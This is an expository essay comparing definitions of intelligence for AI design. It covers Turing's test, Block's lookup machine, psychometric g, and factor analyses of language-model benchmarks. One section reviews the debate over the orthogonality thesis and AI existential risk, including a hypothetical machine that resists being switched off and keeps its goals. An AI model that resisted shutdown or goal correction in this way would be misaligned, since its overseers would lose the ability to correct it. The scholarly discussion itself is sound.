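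The table below applies these definitions and Nilsson's to the thermostat, the calculator and the other test cases. The definitions by Minsky and by Rich and Knight cover the field of AI rather than intelligence, so their columns show whether building a machine to match each case would count as AI.

| Case | Nilsson | Poole and Mackworth | McCarthy | Minsky | Rich and Knight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
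| Thermostat | Very little: no foresight | Very little: suits one goal | Very little | Doubtful: the job takes little thought | No: machines do it better |
| Calculator | Almost none | Very little | Very little: one narrow ability | Yes | Not any more |
| Infant | Low so far | High on learning, low on the rest | Low so far | Unclear | Yes, while infants learn better |
| Expert who can no longer learn | High in familiar settings | High except on learning | High in familiar settings | Yes | Only while the expert beats machines |
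| Table of stored answers | As good as its answers | Acts well but doesn't learn | Unclear: is looking up an answer "computational"? | Yes | No, once it beats people |

Over three editions of *Artificial Intelligence*, Poole and Mackworth expanded the condition about goals in their list. In the first edition (2010), the condition, given in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, didn't mention consequences. They added short-term and long-term consequences in the second edition (2017) and specified effects on society and the environment in the third.

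That addition partly addresses whose interests count, but it is ambiguous, because taking a consequence into account can mean predicting it or caring about it. A company might calculate exactly how much waste it can put in a river before anyone complains. Poole and Mackworth count companies as agents, so if predicting is enough, this company is acting intelligently. They also give no weights for their four aspects, so the list can't rank the infant against the expert. It does give a designer useful advice about training, which is to change the robot's surroundings and instructions during practice, perhaps telling it halfway through an evening to save the cutlery before the glasses, and to measure how quickly it adjusts.

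McCarthy's phrase "computational part" separates intelligence from other causes of success. A softer gripper that halves the robot's breakages makes it better at achieving its goal but no more intelligent, whereas new software that halves them with the old gripper improves the computational part. A designer can therefore train different programs on identical robots and compare the results. In Nilsson's interview with him in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), McCarthy objected to describing artificial intelligence as imitation. He related intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether by a human, "a Martian, or a mechanism".

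However, McCarthy admitted that there was not yet a solid definition of intelligence that didn't depend on human intelligence, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. He complained that chess programs substituted large amounts of computation for understanding, but under his own definition, a program that wins by exhaustive search has still achieved its goal. He settled for calling programs that performed impressively with well-understood mechanisms "somewhat intelligent".

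The word "goals" is also loose. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 post in which Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, asked whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal. He answered that a system has a goal when treating it that way helps an observer understand its behaviour. That test depends on the observer, and it doesn't tell an engineer which goal to give a system. In an AIhub interview, Sutton turned McCarthy's definition into a training target by expressing the goal as reward. A system with a general computational ability to maximise reward would then be intelligent "almost by definition", though someone would still have to choose the reward.

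In *What is an Intelligent System?*, Molina (2026) sees a practical advantage in goal-based definitions, because they let an evaluator judge observed behaviour without understanding the mind. But the measure of success varies with the task. For a car choosing a route, it might be travel time, along with safety, comfort, fuel and tolls. Molina concludes that goal-based definitions don't provide a general test for classifying systems as intelligent, and instead describes the typical properties of intelligent systems.

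Minsky's definition is circular as a definition of intelligence, since it uses the word "intelligence" to specify which tasks qualify. The reference to people gives it some content, because we have a rough idea of what takes intelligence in a person. Rapaport suggests deleting "if done by men" to make the definition less human-centred, but the remaining phrase, "things that would require intelligence", wouldn't indicate what those things are. McCarthy was sometimes just as circular. His lecture draft *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1989) describes the aim of AI as machines that are better than humans at achieving "goals requiring intelligence".

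McCarthy had already defended a kind of circularity in his note *Defining intelligence* (1983). He expected to define intelligence, "understanding", "believes" and "goals" in terms of one another, and to connect only the whole set to behaviour. He compared this to physics, which doesn't define a charmed quark by a direct measurement. The comparison is fair for a developed theory, but no such theory supports Minsky's sentence.

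The reference to people is also misleading. In children, the ability to repeat a long string of digits correlates with other intellectual abilities, but as McCarthy pointed out, the task is trivial for even a very limited computer. In 2007 he thought programs had some abilities that children normally develop only as teenagers but lacked some that two-year-olds have. A designer following Minsky would collect tasks that people find intellectually demanding and train the machine on them. She might start with arithmetic and exam questions and never include tasks people do without thinking, such as picking up a wet glass.

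Rich and Knight avoid the circle by not using the word "intelligence". An evaluator only has to compare a machine's performance with a person's. But the words "at the moment" make the boundary of AI move as machines or people improve, and Wang quotes the joke that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Suppose a robot breaks 3 items in every 1,000 and waiters break 2, so improving the robot counts as AI. Once engineers get its rate down to 1 in 1,000, the work stops counting. If the restaurant then hires waiters who break only 1 in 2,000, improving the same robot becomes AI again, although the robot hasn't changed. In 2007 McCarthy described Go programs as very bad players, but in 2016 a program beat one of the world's best professionals, and Go has not met Rich and Knight's condition since.

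Rich and Knight's definition also leaves out problems that neither people nor computers can solve well, which may be among the most valuable to work on. It does help a designer choose her next project. She can list the tasks where people still do better, train a robot on the one with the widest gap, and switch to another task when the gap closes. Once the robot has closed the gap, it no longer fits the definition, so she can't use the definition to show that the robot is intelligent.

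## Deciding whether inner workings and the choice of goals count

Russell and Norvig judge an agent by how well it acts. If two robots clear every table equally well, they are equally intelligent by this definition, even if one plans its movements and the other looks them up in a list. In the standard version of this approach, someone else supplies the agent's objective. A designer who adopts the standard version therefore takes a position on two questions philosophers still dispute: whether behaviour is enough for intelligence, and whether intelligence includes judging goals as well as reaching them.

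### Turing's game and Ryle's account of skill

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, declined to define "think". If common usage fixed the word's meaning, he wrote, an opinion poll could tell us whether machines think, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether interrogators would misidentify the players as often as they did when the man played.

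Typing keeps appearance and voice out of the contest, and the interrogator can bring up almost any subject. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and gets the answer 105,621 after half a minute. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing doesn't mention the error, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would reveal it. The game therefore rewards resemblance to a person as well as good thinking. Turing accepted that a machine might think in its own way and still lose, and he claimed only that doing well would be enough. He also predicted, without setting a pass mark, that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

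Turing used the example of an oral exam to answer the worry that a machine might merely repeat things. An examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the writer replies that it wouldn't scan. A recording of somebody reading a sonnet couldn't answer such questions.

Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, also located intelligence in what people can do. He thought people act skilfully if they are ready to notice and correct their lapses, improve on their successes and learn from the example of others. A waiter who shifts his grip when a plate starts to slide is acting intelligently rather than repeating a drilled movement out of habit. Ryle treated such skill as a disposition, like the brittleness of glass. Calling a glass brittle means that it breaks easily, without naming a hidden cause.

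Ryle argued against looking for the intelligence of an action in an earlier mental act. Suppose the waiter's grip is intelligent only because he first consulted a rule about plates. He could have consulted the rule stupidly, or picked the wrong one, so the consulting would need a further intelligent act behind it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* uses the same regress against recent accounts in which a person "apprehends" knowledge before acting, since they could still apprehend it badly. According to *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, however, Ryle wasn't trying to define mental dispositions in terms of input and output.

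### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block attacked a theory that defines intelligence by behaviour. He built the theory himself so that he would not be attacking a weak version. Defining intelligence as passing Turing's test would make the test infallible, so he replaced passing with a disposition to pass. He then removed the judge, because people can be too harsh on a machine with an odd style and too easy on a mindless one. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and printing stock questions about them, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In place of the judge, Block assumed that somebody could specify which replies are "sensible". Finally, he changed "disposition" to "capacity", because people who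 are paralysed or feigning stupidity can still be intelligent.

The resulting theory is that intelligence in conversation is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block argues against it as follows.

1. English has a finite number of words, so there is only a finite number of conversations that people can type in an hour.
2. Programmers could in principle record every one in which the second speaker replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
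3. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth.
4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything, and is intelligent according to the theory.
5. But it only searches a list. In Block's words, it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies is the programmers' own.
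6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, and what produces the behaviour matters too.

Block calls this conclusion *psychologism*. His argument depends most on the fifth step, which he supports with a story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he plays brilliantly without having to think about chess. Most people would withdraw their praise on learning his method, which suggests that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances. Psychologism rules out one kind of mechanism, but it doesn't require a machine to work as people do. Block would count Martians as intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information very differently.

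*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing. Block answers that ignorance of this morning's news would not show the machine to be unintelligent, since a person can be intelligent without following events, as Robinson Crusoe was on his island. Telling the machine the news would not expose it either, because the programmers would already have recorded that conversation. If their list of conversations is complete, no question asked within the hour will expose the machine.

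### Whether an impossible machine can refute a definition

The list is too large to build. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) calculates the size of a modest version, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and conversations of 100 words. That allows (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ conversations. Storing a 100-word reply to each takes about 1,300 bits, at about 13.3 bits per word, so the whole list needs roughly 10⁴⁰³ bits. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so storing the list at one bit per atom would take about 10³²³ universes.

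Most of those conversations are gibberish, but leaving them out hardly helps. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰ made sense, 10³⁰⁰ would remain. Restricting the test to the 850 words of Basic English, as Block suggests, reduces the number of 100-word conversations to about 10²⁹³, but the number of possible conversations still passes the number of atoms at 28 words.

Block estimated that an hour's test would require roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, but he replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. The theory he was attacking is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so one conceivable exception refutes it. He also pointed out that real people get bored and misread questions, so a much smaller list combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's might perform as well as they do.

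Block's reply works as an argument about what the word "intelligence" means, because a physical limit on storage can't make looking up an answer a form of thought. An explication of Carnap's kind has a different purpose, and an engineer who wants to sort the machines people can build may tolerate a definition that misclassifies one nobody can build. Block considered this defence too, and answered that nobody had given any reason to expect the behavioural definition to be fruitful. One modest reason is that the engineer can apply it without taking the machine apart.

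A machine of ordinary size can't hold a complete list, so she can also infer something about its inner workings. If it talks sensibly for an hour on subjects she picks at random, it must be producing at least some of its replies in another way. But then she is treating behaviour as evidence of a suitable process, which is closer to Block's view than to the theory he attacked.

### Counting ability against size

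The obvious repair is to require sensible behaviour from a system of reasonable size. Newell and Simon had already described the task of intelligence as averting an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block objected that any such condition limits how the machine produces its replies and therefore concedes his point. Choi accepts a condition of this kind and makes it exact. A system's *intelligence density* is

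log N ÷ C,

where N is the number of independent outputs that it can produce and C is the length in bits of the program and data needed to specify it. Two outputs are independent if knowing one gives no real help in describing the other. For the conversation table, log N is about 1,300 and C about 10⁴⁰³, so its density is around 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

Long multiplication does far better. Choi estimates that the single-digit times table and the rules for carrying take about 800 bits. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, which gives a density of roughly 6.6n ÷ 800, or 0.017 for two-digit numbers and 0.83 for hundred-digit numbers. The density keeps rising with n because the rules never get longer. Choi says a system "knows" a subject if its range of correct outputs can grow without limit while its size stays the same, whereas a system that needs more storage for every new answer has only memorised.

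This deals with the table of stored answers but gives some strange results elsewhere. A circuit that correctly adds any two 64-bit numbers does not count as knowing addition, because longer numbers would require more gates. A small multiplication program has a much higher density than a human brain, whose size Choi puts at about 10¹⁴ bits. Choi regards low density as a consequence of breadth, so density isn't suitable for ranking people against calculators. Choi counts language models among the systems that know, because a finished model has a fixed size. But the criterion also requires a system to keep giving correct answers as problems get longer, which is harder to meet and has to be tested for each model.

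For such a test, Choi usefully suggests giving the system one problem whose answer it could not have stored. There are about 10⁶⁰ pairs of 30-digit numbers, so a machine that multiplies a randomly chosen pair correctly has almost certainly calculated the answer.

A limit on size rules out a stored list of replies, but not every mechanism people might object to. Block also imagines a computer that predicts a philosopher's replies by calculating the movement of every particle in her body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so its program wouldn't have to grow as the conversation went on. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, but he admits he has left that part of his case incomplete. Intuitions about this machine vary much more than intuitions about the list, and many people would say that a perfect simulation of someone thinking is thinking.

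### Intelligence as attempting, failing and revising

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, go further than Block and propose that intelligence is a process of attempting something, failing and revising. They describe this process by seven features: a solver produces and revises many attempts, returns to the problem over time, tolerates uncertainty, responds to the material, decides which problems are worth solving, answers to other people, and changes through practice. Systems made of different materials can have the same features. A honeybee swarm, for example, scouts several nest sites and commits to one only as evidence builds up.

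On their account, two systems are *weakly equivalent* if their outputs match and *strongly equivalent* if they match on the seven features. Turing's test checks only for weak equivalence. Richardson and colleagues give the example of Centaur, a language model adapted using more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks, and often still did when researchers removed the task instructions or made them misleading. People need the instructions to know what they are choosing between, so Centaur probably reached its predictions by a different process from the one people use to choose. The researchers inferred this from how its behaviour responded to changes in its input.

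The proposed definition has trouble with easy success. A mathematician who sees a proof at once has made no failed attempts, but few people would think her less intelligent than a colleague who failed six times first. One could count the years of practice that made the proof easy, but then her intelligence would depend on her history, and a perfect copy of her made this morning would have no intelligence because it had no history. Richardson and colleagues explicitly use "intelligence" for an activity rather than a stored competence, so they may accept some of this. But that usage makes their definition a poor fit for someone who wants to know what a finished robot can do.

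Attempts and revisions are also easy to fake. Block's programmers could have recorded false starts and second thoughts for Aunt Bertha. Richardson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a process from displaying one, and they cite evidence that a language model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect the computation behind its answer. A tester therefore can't rely on the displayed steps alone.

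One of the seven features is about goals. Richardson and colleagues regard deciding which problems are worth solving as part of intelligence, and conclude that no current AI agent does this for itself.

### Whether intelligence includes judging goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, separates intelligence from the choice of goals. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly a capacity for instrumental reasoning, or working out how to achieve a given goal. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal (one pursued for its own sake). A highly intelligent machine might have the sole final goal of counting grains of sand or making paperclips. The thesis allows for exceptions, such as the goal of becoming stupid.

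The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers on AI risk for moving from the claim about possibility to a claim about likelihood, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than the argument warrants.

Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk from two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The argument concludes that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. The first premise uses a general sense of intelligence, in which a superintelligent mind exceeds ours "in virtually all domains of interest". The second uses "intelligence" to mean skill at reaching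 a given goal. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true in its own sense, but that the two don't combine into a valid argument.

Müller and Cannon doubt that one sense of intelligence can serve for both premises. If it is the general sense, they argue, the second premise becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them on ethical grounds and act on the result, so a mind that surpassed ours in every domain should be able to do the same. If it is the instrumental sense, they doubt the first premise. A chess program that considers only the 64 squares threatens no one. In the usual stories, it becomes dangerous when it works out that it can't win if someone switches it off, which requires thinking beyond the board. They compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep reconsidering what the problem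 is and may decide to lose a battle. Once a machine can widen its view that far, they think any line between "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "Some things are more important than me winning at Go" would be arbitrary.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that the line isn't arbitrary. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could consider changing its goal, but argues that it could only compare the options by the standard of its present goal. Suppose a robot aims only to remove as many dishes as possible. It will remove 40 tonight if it keeps that aim, but only 25 if it switches to keeping diners comfortable, because it will wait for people to finish. Since it doesn't already value comfort, it judges both options by the number of dishes removed and keeps its present aim.

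Häggström allows for special cases in which a machine would change its goal. For example, a more powerful machine might promise a paperclip maximiser 10¹⁷ paperclips if it changes its goal, and threaten to destroy the maximiser if it refuses. The maximiser would then switch because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which a thought can be "accessible" to a machine, which may entertain the thought or believe it. A machine can entertain any thought that we can, including that the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence makes it less likely to believe that one. If the machine's only standard is games won, and killing all humans would not change the number of wins, then "killing all humans has negative utility" is just as false as the claim about the moon. This reply assumes that "utility" has no meaning apart from the machine's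 own goal. If there are moral facts that hold for every agent, a superintelligent machine might discover them, and Häggström leaves open what would follow. Müller and Cannon consider two other ways to rescue the argument. One is to assume that no goal is really better than another, but they complain that defenders of the argument have neither stated nor justified this assumption. The other is to assume that a machine might recognise what is right without being motivated to do it. They think that this assumption would need a substantial defence, and that anyone who relied on it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

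Häggström seems right about the machine he describes, which applies one fixed standard to every choice. It is less clear how far his argument applies to trained systems, since training on a reward doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue that reward or any other single goal. Müller and Cannon's appeal to human reflection shows that a clever agent can revise its goals, but not that it will improve them, because some people reflect at length and still choose cruelty.

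Changing the definition can't close either gap. If everyone agreed to call a machine intelligent only if it judged goals wisely, a machine that outplanned every human in pursuit of a terrible goal would be just as dangerous, even though it would not count as intelligent.

### What the two decisions change in training

A designer who decides that behaviour is enough can reward the table-clearing robot for results and test it on tables it hasn't seen. Block's argument is a reason for her to check how many arrangements are possible. If ten different items can each stand in any of 20 places, and may be stacked, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, arrangements. If the robot has room to store a million of them, the chance that it has stored one she picks at random is about one in ten million. If it clears a hundred tables picked this way, it isn't working from a list, although it may rely on a shortcut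 such as always taking the tallest item first.

If she decides that the process matters, she has to look for that shortcut. She can put a heavy base on the tallest glass so that it is no longer the most likely to fall, a test similar to giving Centaur false instructions, or she can examine what the robot's network has learned to represent. Rewarding the robot for describing a plan before it moves would train it to produce descriptions, and she would still need to check that changing the plan changes the movements.

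Her second decision determines whether a bad goal counts as a lack of intelligence. On the instrumental view, a robot that skilfully removes plates from people who are still eating may be highly intelligent, and its bad goal is a separate fault. She then has to make good goals a separate requirement of the intended target, with its own data or reward and its own tests. If she counts judging goals as part of intelligence, the same robot scores badly, but someone still has to specify which judgements are good. A single score would also hide why a robot failed. A robot that drops 20 plates and one that snatches 20 unfinished meals might get the same mark, although the first needs a better grip and the second needs a different reward.

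Separate scores for skill and goals are more useful to her under either definition. She also has no good reason to leave a faulty goal for the robot to correct as it becomes more capable. Häggström's argument implies that a robot with a fixed goal would normally keep it, and Müller and Cannon's argument shows at most that a more general intelligence could change its goal.

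## Defining intelligence by what human test scores have in common

A designer who has separate scores for several skills can check whether robots that do well on one skill also do well on the others. The British psychologist Charles Spearman made this check on people in 1904 and found that those who did better than average on one mental test tended to do better on the rest, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that a single variable, general intelligence or *g*, accounted for the pattern. The *general factor (g)* now means the single statistical factor that summarises this pattern.

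Psychologists measure the pattern with correlations. If two tests have a correlation of 1, a person's score on one predicts their score on the other exactly. If the correlation is 0, one score doesn't help predict the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation across a wide range of mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. When all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, psychologists call the result a *positive manifold*. They have found a general factor in many cultures, and in dogs, orangutans and deer.

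### Extracting a general factor

Suppose several hundred people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation, which means imagining how an object would look if it were turned. Their vocabulary scores correlate at 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with rotation, and their arithmetic scores correlate at 0.42 with rotation.

In Spearman's model, each score combines the person's g with something specific to that test. A test's *loading* is its correlation with g. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Writing v, a and r for the three loadings gives

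v × a = 0.56, v × r = 0.48, a × r = 0.42.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives v² = 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so v = 0.8. Then a = 0.7 and r = 0.6. A squared loading is the share of the variance, or spread, in a test's scores that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, which average about 50%. In real batteries of human tests, the average is usually 40 to 50%.

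Three tests can't show that the model is right, because three equations with three unknowns nearly always have a solution. With a fourth test, the model can fail to fit. If that test has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate 0.40 with vocabulary, 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with rotation. If its correlation with rotation is instead 0.45, the two tests probably share something besides g, such as spatial skill, and the model needs a second, narrower factor.

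Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variance, including variance specific to single tests. For the three tests above, the first component captures 66% of the variance, compared with 50% for Spearman's factor. The first component's percentage has a minimum that depends on the number of tests. With four unrelated tests, it would still be 25%.

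### The same correlations without a general ability

Another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed in 1916 that a positive manifold doesn't require a general ability. In his model, the mind contains many small processes, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Being good at one process doesn't make a person more likely to be good at another.

Suppose there are 10,000 processes of equal importance. Vocabulary draws on 64% of them, arithmetic on 49% and rotation on 36%. By chance, vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 0.64 × 0.49 × 10,000 = 3,136 processes. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they use:

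3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 ÷ 5,600 = 0.56.

The same calculation gives 2,304 ÷ 4,800 = 0.48 for vocabulary and rotation, and 1,764 ÷ 4,200 = 0.42 for arithmetic and rotation. Spearman's model explained these same correlations with one ability. A fourth test wouldn't distinguish the two models either. If it drew on 25% of the processes, it would correlate 0.40 with vocabulary, 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with rotation, just like a test with a loading of 0.5 on g.

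In Thomson's model, tests can correlate with one another without all sharing a common set of processes. If ten tests each draw on a random half of the processes, any two of them correlate at 0.5, but only about one process in a thousand belongs to all ten.

Two later theories explain the correlations differently. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed *mutualism*, the theory that abilities start out separate and help one another develop. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading adds to the child's vocabulary. As a simplified case, suppose two unrelated abilities vary equally and each gains 30% of the other's starting value. Their correlation rises from 0 to 0.6 ÷ 1.09, or about 0.55.

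In *process overlap theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016), some processes matter to far more tests than others. Most hard tests require attention and the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Someone weak in these will do badly on many tests, even with good skills in the subjects tested.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, sorts these positions by distinguishing *psychometric g*, a statistical regularity in the scores, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that causes it. Spearman believed in psychological g and described it as mental energy. Thomson's model, mutualism and process overlap theory accept the regularity, at least in a limited form, but not the single capacity.

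If one capacity lies behind all the scores, training a system to improve that capacity should raise every score. If Thomson is right, there is no single capacity to improve, and the trainer would have to work through all 10,000 processes. Improving 100 of them, chosen at random, would help vocabulary through about 64 and rotation through about 36.

### What g's predictive record settles

As Krakauer reports, g strongly predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. Researchers have also extracted it from independently designed test batteries, and the resulting factors correlate with one another above 0.95.

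That second finding makes Boring's definition of intelligence, as what the tests test, look less arbitrary, because for people the choice of tests makes little difference as long as the battery is varied. The predictions also count in favour of g by Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness, since they connect it with a great deal outside the tests.

However, this record doesn't show what causes the correlations. In Thomson's model, performance in a job that drew on a random half of the processes would correlate √(0.64 × 0.5) = 0.57 with the vocabulary test, so the test would predict performance very well even if there were no general ability. Some of the link with education and work may also arise because schools and employers use test scores to select people. An admissions officer can ignore the cause because either explanation gives the same forecast, but the designer of a learning algorithm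 needs to know it to decide what to build.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

Critics of g have long objected that a single number hides informative differences between abilities. The most widely used answer is a hierarchy with g at the top. Raymond Cattell distinguished *fluid reasoning*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from *crystallised knowledge*, what a person has learned from their culture. John Horn added more broad abilities, and John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor studies arranged abilities in three levels. The psychologist Kevin McGrew combined their work into the *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory*, or CHC. According to an appendix of *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), McGrew lists 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch, above more than 80 narrow ones.

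Each broad ability has its own kind of test. In Raven's matrices, a test of fluid reasoning, people complete a pattern of shapes. Digit span, in which they repeat a string of numbers, tests short-term memory. A pupil with an excellent vocabulary and a poor digit span might get the same overall score as a pupil with the opposite profile, so a teacher would want to see the separate scores too.

The hierarchy describes how people differ, so it can leave out abilities that a mind needs. If everyone has an ability to the same degree, it produces no differences in scores, and factor analysis can't detect it. For example, nearly every adult can put a cup on a table without dropping it, and no factor of intelligence represents that ability. It may still be harder for a robot than vocabulary. A list of requirements for a machine based on CHC should therefore also include the things people do so easily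 that nobody tests them.

### Factors among language models

Ilić and Gignac looked for a positive manifold among language models. In March 2024 they downloaded test results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Many were near-copies of one another, so the researchers removed these in several steps, the last of which compared the models' names and sizes. This left 591 models. They chose 12 benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, to represent four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge.

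The models' scores on different tests were positively correlated (a positive manifold), and they yielded a general factor as well as a narrower one that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. Krakauer reports that the general factor accounts for about 66% of the variance. Larger models tended to score higher on it, though the gains shrank as size increased.

It is less clear what the factor measures. One test of fluid reasoning was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short description, such as a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away. Fluid reasoning is supposed to involve unfamiliar problems, but a model trained on a large part of the web may have processed many similar scenes. In their abstract, Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the scores reflect intelligence or *achievement*, meaning success based on learned material. Krakauer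 interprets their results as favouring achievement and describes the evidence for fluid intelligence as slight.

A general factor among machines may also have a mundane cause. If 40 table-clearing robots differed mainly in their cameras, the ones with better cameras would be better at stacking plates, carrying glasses and sorting cutlery. A general factor would appear in the results, and it would be camera quality. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues that differences in size similarly produce a general factor among language models. In a standard analysis of results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor seemed to be a proxy for model size. When Kearns used a statistical model that represented size separately, that factor disappeared and the fit improved. Size could still give a language model abilities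 that help with everything, but a researcher who already knows the model's size would learn little from such a factor.

#### Why successive models are not like a sample of people

Unlike the people whose test scores psychologists use to extract g, each model is designed to improve on earlier ones, and this alone can make scores on different tests correlate. Suppose four early models score (20, 20), (20, 30), (30, 20) and (30, 30) on two tests, and four later ones score (80, 80), (80, 90), (90, 80) and (90, 90). The correlation between the tests is 0 within each generation but 0.97 across all eight models. Psychologists would have the same problem if they tested four-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds together, so they compare children of the same age.

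Krakauer identifies two further differences. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet, so two scores may rise together because the same text helped with both. Developers also improve their models with the benchmarks in mind, whereas most people don't spend months preparing for an intelligence test. Many models on Hugging Face are also adaptations of the same few originals. Comparing names can't reliably identify these adaptations, so the 591 models provide less independent evidence than 591 people would.

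Krakauer's own data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 major models released between February 2019 and December 2025, with 42% of the possible scores available. For the 19 models with scores on all five of the main benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance. Removing each benchmark's upward trend over time reduced this to 77%. A general factor therefore remains after allowing for release dates, although shared data and preparation for the tests could still explain it.

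Krakauer also grouped the models by release period and analysed their scores on four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, two levels of mathematics and programming. The first component captured 79% of the variance among three models released up to February 2023, 92% among eight released up to March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among the four released after that. Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of G, and attributes the fall to specialisation. In the middle period, laboratories were all making similar models larger. Later they built some models to reason at length before answering and adapted others for programming.

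The last figure is weak evidence because, as Krakauer acknowledges, a significance test is impossible with four models and four benchmarks. On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, but each period had only seven models. When Krakauer instead pooled the models, adding them one by one in order of release, the share on four benchmarks stayed above 90%.

Ceiling effects could also explain the fall. If every new model scores between 95% and 97% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and the test's correlations with other tests shrink even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before. Krakauer notes that such a benchmark is useless for factor analysis, but doesn't rule out that ceiling effects contributed to the fall.

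Krakauer also sees trade-offs between abilities, because 7 of the 10 correlations left after subtracting the general component from the five main benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. The negative average isn't evidence that models lose one ability by gaining another, since the subtraction would produce most of it by itself. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so what is left over for each model must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that vary equally and always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

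### One vocabulary for people and machines

In 2024, Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai tried to give psychologists and AI researchers a shared set of terms. They defined artificial intelligence, as quoted by Ilić and Gignac, as a system's "maximal capacity to complete a novel standardized task with veridical scoring" by computational means. "Maximal" refers to the best the system can do, so a performance weakened by low effort or poor instructions doesn't count. "Standardized" means everyone faces the same task under the same conditions, and "veridical scoring" means there is a correct answer. These conditions can apply equally to people and machines, such as a pupil solving a puzzle or a robot at an unfamiliar table.

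The most important word in the definition is "novel". It excludes the table of stored answers, and it separates intelligence from what Gignac and Szodorai call *artificial achievement*, which they think may be all that current language models have. The AI researcher François Chollet draws a similar distinction between intelligence and skill. To apply the distinction, a tester has to know what was in the training data. Requiring a correct answer is also a limitation, since it leaves out problems such as which of two impatient diners to serve first.

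Gignac and Szodorai also suggested that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) should refer to a positive manifold among AI systems, whatever their level of ability, because psychologists find g among people with low scores as well as high ones. Most people use the term for a particular level of ability, usually a human one.

Defining general intelligence by correlations between test scores matches psychological usage but gives strange results. A hundred weak programs could show general intelligence if the slightly stronger ones were better at everything, while a hundred programs with perfect scores would show none because their scores would not differ. A single system could be scored for general intelligence only relative to the others in its group. Someone who wants to know whether a particular machine can cope with a wide range of work needs a definition based on its level of performance.

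### Scoring a machine on ten human abilities

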